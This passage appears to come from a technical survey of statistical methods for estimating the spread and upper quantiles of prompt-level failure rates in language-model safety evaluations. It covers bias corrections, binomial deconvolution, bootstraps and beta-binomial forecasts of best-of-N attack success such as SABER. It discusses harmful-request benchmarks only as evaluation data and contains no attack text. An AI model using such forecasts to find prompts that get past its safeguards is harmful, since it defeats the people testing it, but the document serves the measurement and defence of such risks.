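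The theory behind these corrections does not strictly cover yes-or-no outputs. It requires the noise variance to stay above some positive minimum, but the variance of a yes-or-no output, p(1 − p), goes to zero as p does. It also requires continuous noise, while failure counts are whole numbers. Jochmans and Weidner's 2019 draft also rules out skewed noise. The published version drops that condition but assumes that the noise, once rescaled, has the same distribution for every unit. Binomial noise violates this too, because its skewness depends on p.

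Two simulations in the draft give limited reassurance. In one, the correction worked about as well when the noise came from a skew-normal distribution. But a skew-normal distribution always has skewness below 1, while a single yes-or-no output has skewness of about 10 at a failure probability of 1% and 32 at 0.1%. The other simulation used proportions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 and five or ten trials per unit. The corrected estimates were nearly unbiased at every decile, but only one unit in a hundred in that population has a probability below 1%, and the deciles stop at the 90th percentile.

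The corrections can break down when failures are rare. Suppose the fraction of prompts with failure probability above x is e^(−x/0.001), so that the average failure probability is 0.1% and the 99th percentile is 0.46%. With 1,000 prompts and 100 outputs each, the estimated percentile is 1% in about four studies out of five and 2% in nearly all the rest. Each half-sample gives 2%, the smallest nonzero estimate possible with 50 outputs per prompt, so the jackknife gives either 0 or 2%. About 91% of the prompts have no failures, so the analytic correction uses an estimated noise variance of zero for them, as if their failure probabilities were known exactly.

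The jackknife does better on the 1,000 identical prompts, but its estimate is still twice the true value. The 99th percentile is usually 6% in each half-sample, so the corrected estimate is 2 × 4% − 6% = 2%. When prompts do not differ, the overstatement shrinks roughly as 1/√m rather than 1/m, so the jackknife removes only part of it. Both corrections work better for quantiles high enough that the prompts near them fail many times in m outputs.

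### What a few outputs per prompt can reveal

*Deconvolution* takes a different route, working backwards from the noisy data to the distribution of the true values. For failure counts the noise is exactly binomial, so nothing needs approximating and m can stay small. If K_i is the number of failures among prompt i's m outputs, then

P(K_i = k) = E[ C(m, k) p^k (1 − p)^(m−k) ]

where the average is over the distribution of p across prompts. Such a distribution of counts is a *binomial mixture*. Multiplying out the brackets leaves only powers of p up to m, so the data depend only on the first m moments: the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^m. Two populations that share those moments produce the same data, however many prompts the evaluator tests. Here is a pair for m = 2:

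| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probabilities | 50% for 2% of prompts, otherwise 0 | 100% for 0.33% of prompts, 25% for 2.67%, otherwise 0 |
| Both outputs fail | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Exactly one fails | 1% | 1% |
| 99th percentile | 50% | 25% |
| Upper quantile, α = 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 100% |

A third output per prompt would distinguish A from B, since exactly two outputs out of three fail for 0.75% of prompts in A and 0.375% in B. But for any m, some different populations agree on the first m moments. It helps to assume that the prompts' failure probabilities take only a few distinct values. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) cites Henry Teicher's 1961 proof that a mixture of G binomials is recoverable only if m is at least 2G − 1. This is because there are G probabilities and G − 1 free shares to find, and the counts provide only m independent frequencies. Assuming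 a smooth family such as the beta distribution also singles out one population, but it may be the wrong one.

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, recover the distribution from its moments. To estimate the average of p^k, they compute the fraction of size-k subsets of each prompt's m outputs that contain only failures, C(K_i, k)/C(m, k), and average it over prompts. They then use a linear program to choose weights on a fine grid of probabilities so that the resulting distribution's moments are as close as possible to these estimates. On the 1,000 identical prompts, the estimated average of p² would be about 0.0001, the square of the average of p. That leaves almost no room for differences between prompts, so this method can show that the apparent spread is noise.

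The error here is the average gap between the true and recovered probabilities after each set is sorted. For raw estimates it is of order 1/√m, however large n is. The paper's method reduces it to order 1/m when n is large enough, and provably no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(4m) for any n. With m = 100, that lower bound is 0.25 percentage points. An average error of that size can occur when 99% of the probabilities are exactly right and the top 1% are each wrong by 25 points, so a good overall fit is weak evidence about an upper quantile.

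The usual method of fitting is *nonparametric maximum likelihood*, which searches over all distributions Q on the range from 0 to 1 for the one that maximises

Σ_k n_k log ∫ C(m, k) y^k (1 − y)^(m−k) dQ(y)

where n_k is the number of prompts with k failures. Korlakai Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, prove that this achieves the best possible rate, 1/m, while m is at most of order log n. For larger m, up to a limit that grows with n, the best rate is 1/√(m log n), so adding prompts helps very little. They also point out that although the fitted frequencies of the counts are unique, many distributions Q may produce them. Software will return one of these, and its 99th percentile may differ from that of another equally good fit.

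### Intervals that allow for every distribution that fits

A bootstrap or delta-method interval around such a fit accounts for variation in the counts but not for bias in the fitted distribution. In *Bias-Aware Confidence Intervals for Empirical Bayes Analysis*, Ignatiadis and Wager (2019) simulated 10,000 units with normal noise, fitted a smooth distribution to the true effects, and computed nominal 90% intervals for the chance that a unit with a given measurement has a positive effect. Coverage was good in one population but, because of this bias, close to zero in another. Their own intervals add an allowance for the largest bias possible within a class of distributions that the analyst specifies. These intervals are wider, and their reliability depends on the choice of class.

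Collecting more units reduces the error in these quantiles only slowly. Xie (2026), in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, proves that with normal noise, the quantiles of a single unit's true value given its data can be estimated only at a logarithmic rate. If the error shrinks as 1/log n, halving the error at 1,000 units takes a million units. Xie's intervals still had close to nominal coverage in simulations, so a slow rate does not by itself make an interval invalid.

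Another approach is to report the full range of answers that the data permit. Gu, Ignatiadis and Shaikh (2025), in *Reasonable uncertainty*, explain a method called *F-localization*, which in the present setting has these steps:

1. Construct a 95% confidence set for the distribution of failure counts.
2. Consider every distribution of p whose implied counts fall within that set.
3. Report the smallest and largest tail share among them.

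If the set contains the true distribution of counts, step 2 includes the true distribution of p, so the interval has at least 95% coverage. The same set is valid for all thresholds simultaneously, and an upper limit for the quantile q_α is the lowest threshold at which the largest tail share is at most α. If no distribution of p fits, either the sample was unusual by chance or the binomial model is wrong, perhaps because outputs to the same prompt were not independent.

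Gu and colleagues applied this to an experiment in Mexico City in which researchers sent employers fictitious job applications from men and women. Kline and Walters had earlier analyzed the same experiment, allowing for the many distributions that fit the same frequencies but treating those frequencies as exact. They concluded that an employer who called back one woman and no men had at least a 74% chance of discriminating against men. Allowing for sampling error lowered that bound to 2%. For employers who called back four women and no men, the bound fell only from 97% to 88%. A method designed for one quantity at a time gave bounds of 1% and 92%, so giving up simultaneous coverage tightened only the second bound.

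The choice of confidence set in step 1 is critical for upper quantiles. The DKW inequality is the generic option, but it is again too loose in the tail. With data from the 1,000 identical prompts, the DKW set would include a population in which 4% of prompts always fail, so the upper limit for the 99th percentile would be 100%.

Basu, Brill and Yekutieli (2023), in *Exact confidence intervals for the mixing distribution from binomial mixture distribution samples*, test one quantile at a time. Their method works with any statistic that moves in a consistent direction as prompts become riskier. A simple choice is the number of prompts with at least c failures, where the evaluator fixes c in advance. To test whether q_α could be as high as x, consider the population of this kind that produces the fewest high counts: a fraction α of prompts at x and all the others at 0. The number of prompts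 with c or more failures is then binomial, with n trials and probability

α × P(a prompt with failure probability x fails at least c times in m outputs)

The evaluator rejects a value x if, assuming x is the true value, the probability of a number as low as the observed one is 5% or less. The lowest rejected x is an exact one-sided 95% upper limit.

For the population in which every prompt fails 1% of the time, set c so high that about nine studies in ten find no prompt with that many failures. When a study finds none, the upper limits for the 99th percentile are:

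| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | c | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 7 | 5.4% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 8 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 2.1% |

The first limit is above the misleading estimate of 4%, but unlike the bootstrap interval, the range it allows includes the true value. The other two rows each use a million outputs, and there it is better to sample more from the same prompts than to add prompts. The opposite is true for an average. Choosing these values of c required knowing the answer beforehand. Basu and colleagues instead tune a similar setting on 10% to 20% of the units and compute the interval from the rest. Their preferred statistic comes from a flexible Bayesian fit to the counts, which the R package mcleod implements.

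The paper's example has 80 units with 20 trials each and a true 40th percentile of 0.433. If each unit's probability were known exactly, the upper limit on that percentile would be 0.47. Estimated from the counts, the limit was 0.72 with the simplest statistic and 0.632 with the Bayesian fit and a good setting. The paper also gives the lowest limit possible with unlimited units, which is 0.707 with two trials per unit, 0.607 with 20, 0.511 with 200 and 0.473 with 1,000. So 80 exactly known probabilities would be about as informative as an infinite number of units with 1,000 trials each. These minimums apply to tests of the type used in the paper. It is an open question whether another method could do better without assuming a shape for the distribution of probabilities.

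Lower limits on the tail share can be more informative, because high counts in many prompts are hard to explain without some high failure probabilities. *Estimating the number and effect sizes of non-null hypotheses* (2020) gives an example with 10,000 treatments, each measured once with normal noise of standard deviation 1. Individual tests with a Bonferroni correction identified only 0.3% of the treatments as having any effect, but the measurements taken together showed that at least 9% had an effect of 1 or more and at least 4% had an effect of 2 or more. An evaluator could similarly establish that some share of prompts is dangerous before knowing which ones. None of these papers tests its intervals on language models, where the probabilities of interest are often far below 1%.

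## Inference for a fixed set of prompts and for the population behind it

Suppose we evaluate 1,000 prompts and estimate that the 99th percentile of their failure probabilities is 23%. We can use this estimate for both the fixed prompt set and the population the prompts were drawn from, but the two need different confidence intervals.

Write q̂ for the estimated quantile, q_n for the quantile of the true failure probabilities of the n tested prompts, and q for the quantile in the population. The error then splits into two parts:

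q̂ − q = (q̂ − q_n) + (q_n − q)

With unlimited outputs from each prompt, the difference q̂ − q_n would vanish because it comes from noise in the outputs, but q_n − q would stay the same because it comes from the draw of prompts. Galvao and colleagues study this split in economic panels, which are repeated measurements of the same people, firms or funds. They find that the error for the population, q̂ − q, shrinks as n^(−1/2), while the error for the fixed set, q̂ − q_n, shrinks as n^(−1/2)m^(−1/4).

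### Where the fourth root comes from

A quantile depends on how many estimates fall below it, so noise in a prompt's estimate matters only if it moves the estimate across the quantile. Noise of size 1/√m can do this only for prompts within about 1/√m of the quantile, and there are roughly n/√m of those. The share of estimates below the quantile therefore has a variance of about (n/√m)/n², or 1/(n√m), and the fixed-set rate is the square root of that variance.

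Noise from every prompt contributes to the error of an average, and the fixed-set error falls as n^(−1/2)m^(−1/2). For a given set of prompts, halving the error requires four times as many outputs for an average and sixteen times as many for a quantile.

With σ for the standard deviation of a single output at the quantile and f for the density of failure probabilities there, the May 2026 version of the paper implies these large-sample standard errors:

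fixed set: √[ σ / (√π × f × n × √m) ]

population: √[ τ(1 − τ)/n ] / f

In the population used earlier, the fraction of prompts with risk above x is e^(−x/0.05), and the 99th percentile is 23%. With 1,000 prompts and 100 outputs each, the standard error of the estimated 99th percentile is 1.1 percentage points for the fixed set and 1.6 for the population. With 400 outputs each, the standard error falls to 0.8 for the fixed set but stays at 1.6 for the population. Neither formula includes the upward bias from noisy estimates, which is about 1.5 points here with 100 outputs per prompt.

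The population formula is the same as the earlier one for exactly known scores, so it does not contain m. Output noise shifts the estimated quantile but, to a first approximation, does not increase the variance.

Galvao and colleagues apply both kinds of interval to 187 mutual funds, each followed for 228 months. The 95% interval for the 90th percentile of monthly returns beyond what market factors explain has a lower bound of 0.05% for the wider market of funds and 0.09% for the 187 funds.

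### Two bootstraps

The May version proposes a separate bootstrap for each target:

- For the fixed set, keep every prompt, redraw the m outputs within each, and recompute the quantile.
- For the population, redraw the outputs within each prompt, then redraw n prompts along with their redrawn outputs, and recompute the quantile.

The population bootstrap adds noise to estimates that are already noisy. The added noise made the percentile interval worse in the previous section, but it helps if the evaluator uses the differences between the redrawn quantiles and q̂. It pushes the redrawn quantiles above q̂ by about as much as the original noise pushed q̂ above q, so the differences estimate the bias in q̂. The interval runs from 2q̂ minus the 97.5th percentile of the redrawn quantiles to 2q̂ minus the 2.5th. In the example, q̂ is typically about 24.5% and the redrawn quantiles centre near 26%,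 so this interval centres near the true 23%.

Resampling whole prompts and keeping their original estimates does not have this advantage. *Panel Data Analysis with Heterogeneous Dynamics* (2018) proves that this kind of bootstrap reproduces an estimate's random variation but misses its bias, and advises caution when each unit (here, each prompt) has few observations.

Taking differences removes the bias only if the failure probabilities are spread smoothly around the quantile and n is not much larger than m². For the 1,000 identical prompts with a true failure probability of 1%, the redrawn quantiles ran from 5% to 6% around an estimate of 4%. Taking differences changes that range to 2% to 3%, which is closer to the true value but still too high.

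Galvao and colleagues tested both bootstraps on the 70th percentile of units whose true values were either random draws or evenly spaced fixed values. Each figure is the coverage of a nominal 95% interval over 100,000 simulated data sets:

| Units × measurements | Random units, population bootstrap | Random units, fixed-set bootstrap | Fixed units, population bootstrap | Fixed units, fixed-set bootstrap |
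|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 80 | 84% | 43% | over 99% | 87% |
| 40 × 40 | 89% | 54% | over 99% | 82% |
| 80 × 20 | 93% | 62% | 99% | 81% |
| 80 × 80 | 89% | 48% | over 99% | 82% |

Using the fixed-set bootstrap for a claim about the population is the more serious mistake, because the intervals then contain the true value only about half the time. Using the population bootstrap for a claim about the fixed set gives intervals that are too wide.

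Coverage is less stable away from the middle of the distribution. With 40 units and 40 measurements, the population bootstrap had 73% coverage at the 10th percentile and 96% at the 90th. Galvao and colleagues attribute the good result at the 90th to sampling variability, but with 100,000 data sets the random error in that figure is below 0.1 percentage points. More likely, the design happens to suit the method at the 90th percentile, so the result gives little reason to trust the method at the 99th.

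The fixed-set bootstrap has a more basic problem, which is that its coverage for fixed units stays near 80% as the data grow. It was still 81% in a regression design with 160 units and 160 measurements. The simulations and a direct calculation suggest that the method is not valid in large samples, although the May version has a proof that it is. By chance, the noisy estimates near q̂ are more crowded on one side than on the other, so fresh noise moves more of them across q̂ in one direction. This shifts the redrawn quantiles by a random amount comparable to their spread. For evenly spaced units and normal noise, the calculated coverage tends to 80%, which almost exactly matches the simulations.

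Software for the bootstrap approach already exists: Roudane (2026), in *XTHETEROQUANT*, provides two bootstrap intervals for the estimator in the statistics package Stata.

### The smoothed estimator

The November 2026 version compares five intervals, none of them a bootstrap. It also changes the estimator. Ordinarily each prompt's estimate is either at or below x or above it. The new version gives each prompt a partial count:

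F̂(x) = (1/n) Σ_i Φ( √m (x − p̂_i) / σ̂_i )

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function and σ̂_i is the estimated standard deviation of a single output, essentially √(p̂_i(1 − p̂_i)). A prompt whose estimate equals x counts as 50% below x, and one whose estimate is two standard errors lower counts as 98% below. The estimated quantile q̂ is the x at which F̂(x) = τ.

Because F̂ is smooth, it has a slope F̂′, and a plug-in standard error for the fixed set follows from the delta method:

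SE(q̂) = (estimated standard deviation of F̂ at q̂ from output noise) / F̂′(q̂)

For the population, √(τ(1 − τ)/n) replaces the numerator.

The formula treats the noise in each p̂_i as normal, but failure counts are skewed. A prompt whose estimate comes out too high also tends to get too large a σ̂_i. The bias correction deals with both problems by subtracting B̂/m from q̂. For yes-or-no outputs it reduces to

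B̂ = [ Σ_i γ̂_i (u_i² − 1) φ(u_i) / (6σ̂_i³) ] / [ Σ_i φ(u_i) / σ̂_i ]

where u_i = √m(q̂ − p̂_i)/σ̂_i, φ is the standard normal density and γ̂_i = 4p̂_i(1 − p̂_i)(1 − 2p̂_i).

The correction matters when n is large relative to m^(3/2). In simulations of the median with 4,001 units and 100 skewed measurements each, the uncorrected 95% interval excluded the true value 16.2% of the time, while the corrected interval excluded it 5.0% of the time, as intended. For the lower quartile, the correction reduced the error rate from 19.9% to 5.3%. With 249 units and the same 100 measurements each, the uncorrected interval's error rate was 6.5%, already close to the intended 5%.

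### Local balance

These good results depend on how the true values lie around the quantile. Noise moves some prompts up past q_n and others down past it. If the two movements cancel, the share below q_n stays at τ and the estimate centres on the right value. If prompts are denser or closer on one side, the movements do not cancel. Galvao and colleagues call the required cancellation *local balance*. To state it, let H_n(x) be the average of F̂(x) over the noise, treating the noise as normal:

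H_n(x) = (1/n) Σ_i Φ( √m (x − p_i) / (√2 σ_i) )

The √2 appears because the partial counts blur each prompt a second time, on top of the noise already in its estimate. Local balance requires that

|H_n(q_n) − τ| is much smaller than n^(−1/2)m^(−1/4)

so that the imbalance is negligible next to the random error.

Some fixed sets meet the condition in large samples, such as a grid of credit scores along which the default rate changes smoothly. The simulations break the condition by doubling the distance from the target to every unit above it. This leaves the lower quartile unchanged but spreads out the units just above it. With 1,001 units and 500 measurements each, the normal intervals excluded the true lower quartile about 34% of the time. Without balance, they excluded the true median about 82% of the time. The bias correction made almost no difference because it corrects for skewness in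 the measurements, not for the arrangement of the units.

Larger samples can make this worse. For the lower quartile, the error rate was only 15% with 401 units and 250 measurements. As the data grew, the interval narrowed faster than the displacement shrank.

Many benchmarks began as random samples of prompts, and random sampling does not ensure local balance either, as Galvao and colleagues point out. Chance alone leaves more close neighbours on one side of q_n. With normal noise, the resulting displacement has a standard deviation about 1.2 times the reported standard error. Averaged over many randomly drawn sets, a nominal 95% interval for q_n would therefore have only about 79% coverage, however large the sets are.

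In the upper tail, blurring also biases the estimate upward, because prompts become sparser towards the top. In the example with 100 outputs per prompt, the double blurring raises the expected share of prompts above 23% from 1% to 1.6%. This increase of 0.6 percentage points is four times the share's standard error of about 0.15 points, so the normal interval would usually lie above the true percentile. The simulations of the smoothed estimator cover only the median and the lower quartile, so they give no evidence that it works this far into the upper tail.

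### Why no method can supply the missing condition

Galvao and colleagues prove that no method, whether a formula or a bootstrap, can reliably measure the imbalance and adjust for it in every set of prompts. Their proof compares two sets that differ in a single prompt.

Suppose that the prompt at the quantile has a failure probability of 23%, and that its nearest neighbours are at 21% and 25%. If its failure probability were 24% instead, the true quantile q_n would also rise by one point, which is about one standard error. But an estimate of that prompt's own failure probability from 100 outputs has a standard error of 4.2 points, so the change would alter the probability of any event in the data by at most about 10 percentage points. The estimate q̂ would hardly change either, because it depends on all the prompts near the quantile.

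The error q̂ − q_n therefore has quite different centres for the two sets, although the data are nearly the same. Any method, analytic or resampling, will give nearly the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. As n and m grow, with n growing faster than √m, the difference in the data vanishes while the shift stays at one standard error. In the limit, any estimate of the error distribution is substantially wrong at least half the time for one of the two sets.

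The same comparison rules out a preliminary test for local balance, because one set has it and the other does not. It also shows that an interval that keeps its coverage for every set must, with some positive probability, be at least a constant multiple of 1/√m long. Adding prompts cannot reduce this lower bound, so an evaluator can achieve the faster rate n^(−1/2)m^(−1/4) only by assuming local balance.

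### A conservative interval

Galvao and colleagues also give an interval that does not need local balance. For any value x, let

p̄(x) = (1/n) Σ_i Φ( −√m |x − p̂_i| / σ̂_i )

This is roughly the average chance that a prompt's true failure probability lies on the other side of x from its estimate. The interval allows the share below x to be wrong by twice that amount:

- Moving down from q̂, the lower limit is the first x at which F̂(x) + 2p̄(x) = τ.
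- Moving up from q̂, the upper limit is the first x at which F̂(x) − 2p̄(x) = τ.

The interval's coverage tends to 100% as the data grow, so the evaluator cannot set the coverage to 95%. In the lower-quartile simulations, the interval almost always contained the true value, whether or not the design was balanced. The exception was a design with 101 units and 1,500 measurements, where the interval missed the true value 8% of the time because too few units lay near the quantile.

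An application to US mortgages shows what the caution costs. For each of 181 credit scores, Galvao and colleagues compared 449 loans made in 2007 with 449 made in 2009, and measured how far the rate of serious delinquency within 24 months had fallen. These are yes-or-no outcomes, like failures. The intervals, in percentage points, are:

| Interval | Median across scores | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
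| Fixed set, normal | 2.17 to 2.54 | 5.97 to 6.80 |
| Fixed set, bias-corrected | 2.18 to 2.55 | 5.97 to 6.81 |
| Population | 1.90 to 2.80 | 5.53 to 7.24 |
| Fixed set, conservative | 1.04 to 3.96 | 3.29 to 8.08 |
| Fixed set, projection | −2.79 to 7.98 | −1.89 to 14.57 |

The conservative interval for the median is nearly eight times as wide as the normal interval and about three times as wide as the population interval, although inference for a fixed set should be easier. The population interval never excluded the fixed-set quantile in the lower-quartile simulations either, even without balance, but it is not guaranteed to include it.

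To build the projection interval for failure probabilities, the evaluator would first compute a Clopper-Pearson (exact binomial) interval for each of the n prompts, with a Bonferroni-corrected error probability of 5%/n. The evaluator would then sort the lower and upper limits separately and take the τ-quantile of each list. This guarantees coverage for any fixed set of prompts if the outputs to each prompt are independent. For the 1,000 identical prompts with 100 outputs each, the interval would typically run from 0.2% to 18%, which contains the true 1% but is too wide to be of much use.

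### Prompts with no observed failures

A practical advantage of the projection interval is that it still works when a prompt has no failures. In the smoothed estimator, such a prompt has σ̂_i = 0 and the formula divides by zero. The theory for that estimator excludes this case, as Jochmans and Weidner's does. In the mortgage data, Galvao and colleagues set a floor of 0.01, which they needed for one credit score at 24 months and for 21 scores at 12 months. Most prompts in a safety evaluation might need such a floor.

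With 100 outputs, that floor gives a prompt without failures a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. Yet a prompt that fails 1% of the time has no failures in 37% of such tests, and its true standard error is 1 point. How much this matters depends on the quantile. If the quantile is around 23%, a prompt near it almost always fails at least once in 100 outputs, so the floor is harmless. But in the earlier population whose 99th percentile is 0.46%, a prompt at that percentile has no failures in 63% of tests. Most of the prompts that should determine the quantile would then enter the calculation as zeros with almost no uncertainty.

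### When it is unknown whether prompts differ at all

The even and concentrated populations at the start had the same overall failure rate but very different standard errors, and an evaluator rarely knows in advance which of them a model resembles. Fernández-Val, Gao and colleagues (2022) examine the same difficulty in workers' income data in *Dynamic Heterogeneous Distribution Regression Panel Models*, and explain it with a simple average. The variance of an average has the two terms given at the start, the first for differences between prompts and the second for output noise. If prompts differ a lot, the first term dominates and the error shrinks as n^(−1/2), while if they hardly differ, the second dominates and the error shrinks as (nm)^(−1/2). In between, the rate depends on how Var(p_i) compares with 1/m.

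The obvious plug-in method estimates the two terms separately and adds them. It uses the scatter of the p̂_i to estimate Var(p_i), but that scatter already includes output noise, so the noise is counted twice. The double counting is negligible when prompts differ greatly, but when they do not differ, the estimated variance is about twice the true one, and adding more prompts does not correct this. Leaving out the term for differences between prompts makes the interval far too narrow if prompts do differ.

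A bootstrap that redraws whole prompts with all their outputs stays valid either way, because the redrawn averages reflect the total scatter of the p̂_i, which counts each source of variation once. Fernández-Val and colleagues compared the three methods in simulations with 100 units and 10 measurements each, raising the variance between units from zero to the variance of a single measurement. The bootstrap standard error was very close to the true value throughout. With no differences between units, the plug-in standard error works out about 37% too large. When the variance between units equals that of a single measurement, the version that omits differences gives less than a third of the correct standard error.

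*Uniform Inference for Characteristic Effects of Large Continuous-Time Linear Models* (2017) gives the same argument for redrawing whole units in an earlier financial setting. The bootstrap is unnecessary for a plain failure rate because Miller's formula also uses the total scatter of the p̂_i and is equally robust. It is more useful for complicated functions of the data, for which Fernández-Val and colleagues first remove the bias that noisy estimates cause.

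That step is essential for an upper quantile because redrawing whole prompts does not correct the shift that noise causes in the interval's centre, as the example of 1,000 identical prompts showed.

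## Modelling the spread of failure probabilities with a beta distribution

An evaluator who assumes a shape for the distribution of failure probabilities can separate real differences between prompts from estimation noise with only a few outputs per prompt. The usual choice is a beta distribution, which gives the *beta-binomial model*:

p_i ~ Beta(a, b)

K_i ~ Binomial(m, p_i)

Here K_i is the number of failures among the m outputs to prompt i. The beta density is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1), so a controls its shape near zero and b its shape near 1. (Most papers call these parameters α and β.) When a is below 1, prompts crowd towards zero. The average failure probability is a/(a + b), and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the correlation between two outputs to the same prompt:

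ρ = 1/(a + b + 1)

This is the ρ in the design effect, so a fitted beta distribution also shows how much information repeated outputs add.

### Fitting counts instead of estimated rates

Averaging the binomial probability of k failures over the beta distribution gives

P(K_i = k) = C(m, k) × Be(k + a, m − k + b) / Be(a, b)

where Be is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density integrate to 1. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all prompts and chooses the a and b that make the product largest. The tail share and the upper quantiles then follow from the fitted curve.

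Fitting a beta distribution directly to the estimates p̂_i treats sampling noise as real differences between prompts. If the distribution matches the mean and variance of the estimates, it implies a correlation of ρ + (1 − ρ)/m instead of ρ. For 1,000 identical prompts that fail 1% of the time, with 100 outputs each, this method gives a distribution with a ≈ 1 and b ≈ 98, whose 99th percentile is 4.6%. The count likelihood accounts for binomial noise, so fitting with it gives a distribution concentrated near 1%.

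The shortcut also breaks down when a prompt has no failures, because the logarithm of a beta density is usually infinite at zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, avoided this by sorting the estimates into bins and fitting the distribution to the number in each bin. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested that method on 10,000 simulated probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The binned fit put too much weight near zero, while the count likelihood fitted well.

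### At least one failure in N attempts

Let R(N) be the chance that a randomly drawn prompt produces at least one failure in N attempts. A prompt with failure probability p produces none with probability (1 − p)^N. Multiplying this by the beta density only changes the exponent of (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + N − 1, so the average is another ratio of beta functions:

1 − R(N) = Be(a, b + N) / Be(a, b) = [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + N)/Γ(a + b + N)]

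Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. By Stirling's approximation, the last ratio is close to N^(−a) for large N, so

1 − R(N) ≈ [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × N^(−a)

With a = 0.4 and b = 4, 9% of outputs are failures on average. R(N) is 74% at 100 attempts, 89% at 1,000 and 96% at 10,000.

For any single prompt, the chance of no failure in N attempts shrinks exponentially with N. The average over prompts shrinks more slowly because the prompts that have not failed after N attempts are mostly those with p_i below about 1/N, and the beta distribution puts a share of prompts proportional to N^(−a) in that range. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already used a beta distribution to derive such a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the power law holds exactly when the density of p_i near zero is itself a power law. In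 their data, Llama 3 8B failed on every prompt within the sampling budget, had no such concentration near zero, and its 1 − R(N) fell faster than any power law.

### SABER

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method called SABER. Their main version fits a to the counts but anchors the curve on the share of prompts with no failure in m outputs, Û:

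R̂(N) = 1 − Û × (m/N)^â

They tested it on 159 harmful requests in 12 combinations of model, judge and method of varying the request. For each request, they drew 100 of 10,000 reference outputs to predict R(1,000). The mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points. A naive estimate, which puts each p̂_i into 1 − (1 − p̂_i)^N, was off by 12.04 points on average, largely because it gives a failure probability of zero to any prompt with no failures in 100 outputs.

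The method also works when prompts have different numbers of outputs, since the likelihood uses each prompt's own m. Feng and colleagues gave each request a random number of outputs between 1 and 100 and predicted R(200). They used the fitted a and b without the anchor, which did better in this setting. In the six combinations involving GPT-4.1-mini, the errors averaged 2.5 points, compared with 13.8 for the naive estimate. Kazdan and colleagues choose the budgets adaptively, sending each new attempt to the prompt with the fewest failures so far. The likelihood remains valid because each choice depends only on outcomes already observed.

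With a fixed total of 10,000 outputs from a simulated population, Feng and colleagues estimated the parameter *a* most precisely when they used about ten outputs for each of 1,000 prompts. This result supports using many prompts with few outputs each, but only if the beta shape is right. The curves fitted to their real data also imply average failure rates of 3% or more, so the tests provide little evidence about models that fail once in 10,000 outputs.

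### An interval for the forecast

For a 95% interval, Feng and colleagues compute â ± 1.96 standard errors and put both ends into the anchored formula. This treats Û as known, although it too is an estimate. The delta method allows for both errors:

Var(R̂) ≈ (m/N)^(2a) × [ U²L² Var(â) + Var(Û) − 2UL Cov(â, Û) ], where L = ln(N/m)

SABER's interval includes only the Var(â) term. The covariance is negative, because a sample with unusually many failure-free prompts lowers â, so both missing terms widen the interval. With 159 prompts drawn from the population with a = 0.4 and b = 4, and 100 outputs each, the typical intervals for R(1,000) are:

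| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored, error in â only | 1.2 points | 86.9% to 91.5% |
| Anchored, both errors | 2.5 points | 84.7% to 94.3% |
| Fitted a and b, no anchor | 2.4 points | 84.6% to 94.1% |

By this calculation, SABER's anchored interval would cover the population value only about 65% of the time. Feng and colleagues checked their standard errors for â and b̂ by simulation but report no coverage test for the interval. Their 1.66-point forecasting error can't replace that test because it compares predictions with further outputs from the same 159 requests, which leaves out the random variation in which requests were drawn.

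The delta-method interval without the anchor is the simplest correction. It uses the full covariance of â and b̂, which Feng and colleagues derive.

### Two bootstraps and a posterior

A *parametric bootstrap* reaches a similar interval by simulation:

1. Fit a and b to the observed counts.
2. Draw n new failure probabilities from the fitted beta distribution, and m outputs for each.
3. Refit the model and recompute R(N), or whatever else is of interest.
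4. Repeat, and take percentiles.

A bootstrap over prompts instead redraws the observed prompts with their counts, then refits the model. It gives intervals similar to those from the parametric bootstrap when the beta shape is right and failures are plentiful. If the shape is wrong, neither bootstrap corrects the fitted value, but the prompt bootstrap still reproduces how much that value varies from sample to sample, whereas the parametric bootstrap reproduces only the variation expected under the model.

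If no prompt fails, both bootstrap intervals again have zero width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding an imaginary individual to the data before resampling clusters, so that some redrawn samples contain it. Here, that would mean adding an imaginary prompt with a failure. The interval then has some width, but that width depends on the imaginary data.

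A Bayesian analysis puts priors on a and b and reports a posterior interval. With plenty of data and weak priors, this interval agrees with the bootstrap intervals, but with no failures, the prior largely determines the upper limit. The analysis also gives a posterior for each prompt's failure probability. If a and b are known, the posterior for prompt i is a beta distribution with parameters a + K_i and b + m − K_i. Drawing from these posteriors gives intervals for the fixed prompt set, whereas the two bootstraps above give intervals for the prompt population.

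*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses the posterior for each prompt to decide which prompt to sample next. On tests of AI agents, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer outputs to estimate a threshold-based summary across prompts. It had little advantage on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, because the model behaved the same way on nearly all of them.

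### When the shape is wrong

Suppose one prompt in ten fails 20% of the time and the other nine are nearly safe. An evaluator draws 1,000 prompts, samples 100 outputs from each and uses a fitted beta distribution to predict R(10,000). The result depends on what "nearly safe" means:

| Failure probability of the other 90% | True R(10,000) | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 16% to 23% |
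| 1 in 100,000 | 19% | 16% to 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 67% | 18% to 25% |

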